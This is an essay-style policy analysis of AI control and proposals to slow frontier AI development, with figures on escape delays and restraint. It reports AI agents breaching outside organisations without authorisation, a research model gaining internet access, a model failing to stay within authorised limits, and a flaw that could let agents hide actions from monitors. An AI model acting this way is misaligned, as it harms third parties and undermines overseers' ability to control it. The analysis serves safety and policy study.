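The objection was hypothetical when Kulveit made it, but in 2026 AI agents from several companies accessed outside systems without authorisation. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations. Pistillo and colleagues write that incidents in 2026 involved all the leading AI companies. They class these incidents as "bounded" losses of control, meaning that people could contain them, though possibly at great cost.

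The Hugging Face incident did little tangible damage, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* But the problem extended beyond that attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Both companies then paused or delayed some of their work.

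| Company | Response | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | paused some training of its latest models (announced in August) | two weeks |
| Anthropic | paused some higher-risk training environments (announced in August) | several weeks |
| OpenAI | paused training of its most capable models (September) | 11 days |
| Anthropic | delayed training its next model (from November to January) | at least six weeks |

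OpenAI's September pause followed another incident, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company resumed training on 1 October after tightening its security, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. By late November, the company had released the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

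Anthropic's delay is the longest in the table with a stated length. It applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said no security incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company may extend it, but that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are to follow. This is a small example of a company using a delay for the purpose defenders of control intend.

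### The political response

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. But he noted the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. The White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before their wide release, and some AI leaders supported a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry-wide body to test them. Employees of AI companies called for a slower pace in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

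In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow, but not halt, improvements to its models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two". He wanted outside evaluators in every leading company, common standards among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with China.

President Trump said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later, he and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce the accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police".

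Two months later, Lotz reported that states were still leading AI regulation in the United States, though calls for federal restrictions were growing. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI had begun to allow some form of embedded evaluators. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, had also proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as the year before, ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

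### What the incidents can say about warnings

Nobody can test whether companies and governments would have done less in 2026 if control had been better. Some of the calls for action would probably have come anyway. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei already wanted mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities in June, before the Hugging Face incident. By September he also wanted slower progress, but he cited both the incident and the speed of AI development since the summer, so it is hard to tell how much the incident changed his mind.

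Companies may have commercial motives too. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and raised $81.3 billion in November. Investors might welcome a slower and cheaper race, or punish a company that seemed to be falling behind, so it is unclear whether the planned share sale pushed Anthropic towards slowing down or away from it.

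OpenAI's tests in the autumn allow a rough comparison between a real incident and a weakness found by deliberate searching. The company had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found before resuming training. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting the safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

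As defenders of control would expect, this testing exposed dangers before they caused harm. But the main response was to fix the flaws, while the Hugging Face incident became part of the case for slowing the whole industry. That fits Kulveit's view that people react more strongly to real accidents. The comparison is weak, because OpenAI ran its tests while already under pressure from the earlier incidents, and a discovered flaw is less serious than an attack.

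The modest political response weakens Kulveit's objection in another way. If agents can attack outside organisations and the main federal result is a voluntary accord, preventing such incidents means giving up less government action. Suppose the chance that a damaging incident leads governments to act is 20%, rather than the 50% in the earlier example. The risk without control then rises from 29% to 37%, and the risk with control is lower even if caught attempts lead to action only 9% of the time. Kulveit could reply that the incidents of 2026 did too little damage to count as moderately large warnings. That may be right, but allowing larger accidents is also more dangerous.

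### How long laws take

In a June essay, Amodei worried that early government action was at least a year behind AI's progress. If better defences quadrupled the length of the tasks an AI must complete to escape, they might delay escape by 2 to 13 months, depending on how fast AI advances. Control could therefore make up for a one-year lag only near the top of that range.

Some AI laws are already in force or due to take effect. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but the European Commission couldn't enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most advanced models, in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. In Illinois, audits begin in 2028. The EU and New York passed their laws before the Hugging Face incident, so they aren't evidence of how governments respond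 to such warnings.

A delay of a few months matters most when a law already has a starting date. If AI would otherwise cross the catastrophe threshold in October 2027 and the Illinois audits begin in January 2028, the audits would come three months too late. An eight-month delay would move the crossing to June 2028 and give auditors five months to look for problems first, though this could prevent a catastrophe only if someone acted on what they found.

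Control helps much less if the law doesn't exist yet. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than five years before it could enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Governments can move faster in an emergency, but it would be unwise to count on eight months being enough for an entirely new law.

Apart from any time it buys, control can also help governments by giving regulators something to check. Nobody knows how to prove that an AI is aligned, but inspectors can test whether a company's monitors detect simulated sabotage, or whether its AIs can break out of a test environment. These tests are imperfect, but they are a more practical basis for a licence than a company's opinion of its AI's motives.

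### Amodei's proposed speed limit

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. The federal law would be a minimum, so states could demand more.

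He also proposed requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop the next one, except for safety work. This would slow the feedback between one generation of AI and the next while still letting companies use the new model for alignment.

Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait of 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing to 50 wouldn't be enough because the driver needs to stop, and he thinks Anthropic has offered to slow only to 85.

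He assumes, optimistically in his view, that Anthropic's models will go through six more generations between the start of full self-improvement and dangerous capability levels. Six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. The real delay would be shorter, because a company could keep using its older models to develop new ones during each wait.

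Häggström objects that slowing down isn't enough if nobody knows where the danger begins. thezvi raises a related doubt in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticising Amodei for asserting without argument that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. If that claim is wrong, waiting periods only postpone the problem unless companies are prepared to stop.

### The proposal for an international halt

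*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes much further. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which might take decades.

The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or basic calculations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Any group of more than 16 advanced AI chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in total in 2025.

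It would also restrict research, because each year better algorithms cut the operations needed to train an equally capable model by about two-thirds. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the proposed limit. At that rate, a developer could train a model as capable as R1 within the limit about 15 months later.

The agreement would have to cover the whole world because a partial halt wouldn't last. The proposal estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

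The proposal calls it "an irresponsible gamble" to rely on AIs to do the alignment research quickly so that the pause can be shorter. Early human-level AIs might not be able to solve the problem. They would also have to be either aligned or misaligned but controllable. According to the proposal, both seem unlikely at first sight, and probably no one could be justifiably confident that at least one is true.

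Only one of these conditions has to hold, so the plan might be safer than one that relied on either condition alone. If each had an independent 30% chance of being true, at least one would be true 51% of the time. But the plan would still fail about half the time, and people would have to know which condition held. If they mistakenly believed that their AIs were aligned, they might remove the controls that were keeping them safe.

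The proposal also argues for stopping early, because once developers have trained an AI that could cause a catastrophe, governments must restrict its use as well as ban new training. Control makes a late halt less dangerous, because a company that has kept the model's weights secure can still limit or stop its use. Nobody can recall a model after it has been stolen or released.

The proposal acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement. It suggests starting with transparency and measures to build trust, then working up to a full halt. Even a year gained through control wouldn't be enough for a halt lasting decades, but it might give governments time to take the first steps.

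### Carlsmith's case for and against restraint

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, takes a position between a brief slowdown and a halt lasting decades. He argues that in scenarios where humanity survives only by taking more time over safety, refusing ever to slow down amounts to planning to die. He thinks governments should at least build the ability to restrain AI development, so that they can use it if the evidence becomes more worrying.

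Delay also has drawbacks. People will die of diseases that a safe superintelligence might have cured, and civilisation will stay exposed to dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Carlsmith estimates that an average person has about a 0.75% chance of dying each year, and he assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe that doesn't involve AI. On these figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this is easy to achieve for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades.

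Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about both domestic regulation and international agreements, but more hopeful about the former. Within one country, an independent agency could require detailed evidence of safety before a company went ahead, much as regulators do for aircraft. International restraint is harder, partly because secret research on algorithms is harder to detect than large data centres. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developers stopped improving, a secret project with a tenth of their computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He therefore thinks a large coalition could probably prevent dangerous development for a few years, but doubts that it could do so for decades.

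Letting development continue once it is safe is also difficult, because an international body might need to know how a new American model works to judge whether it is safe, and the United States would fear that China would learn its secrets. Putting all development into one shared project would avoid some of this, but it might concentrate a dangerous amount of power in a few hands. Restraint could also let authoritarian countries catch up with democracies. Carlsmith says these drawbacks could outweigh the benefits of some kinds of restraint, even while a real risk of misalignment remains.

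He still disagrees with people who would abandon alignment research and work only for a ban. He thinks the main purpose of restraint is to allow time for alignment research, including research by AIs. Control is useful during such a pause because those AIs might be misaligned. Without control, governments might have to either forgo the AIs' help or take a serious risk to get it.

### Whether control weakens the incentive to agree

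Carlsmith argues that a country might prefer to wait if it expected its rival to wait too, contrary to the common assumption that rivals will race whatever the other does. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if the country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

Suppose a future led by your country is worth 1, a future led by the rival is worth v, and extinction is worth nothing. If neither rushes, the surviving future is worth the average of the two:

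value of rushing while the rival waits = 50% × 1 = 0.5

value of both waiting = 90% × (1 + v) / 2

Waiting is better as long as v exceeds about 0.11. So a country can strongly dislike its rival's vision of the future and still prefer to wait, provided it trusts the rival to wait too.

If control cuts the risk of rushing from 50% to 20%, rushing is worth 0.8, and waiting is better only if v is above about 0.78. Rivals who distrust each other would then find it much harder to agree on a slowdown. If the risk really is lower, though, a race would also be less dangerous.

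But a government might overestimate how much control has reduced the risk. Control can make early AIs safer while doing little about superintelligence, the danger an international agreement would be meant to prevent. A government that saw several years without an accident might conclude that its companies could race safely, even though it had learned only that they could contain the AIs they had built so far.
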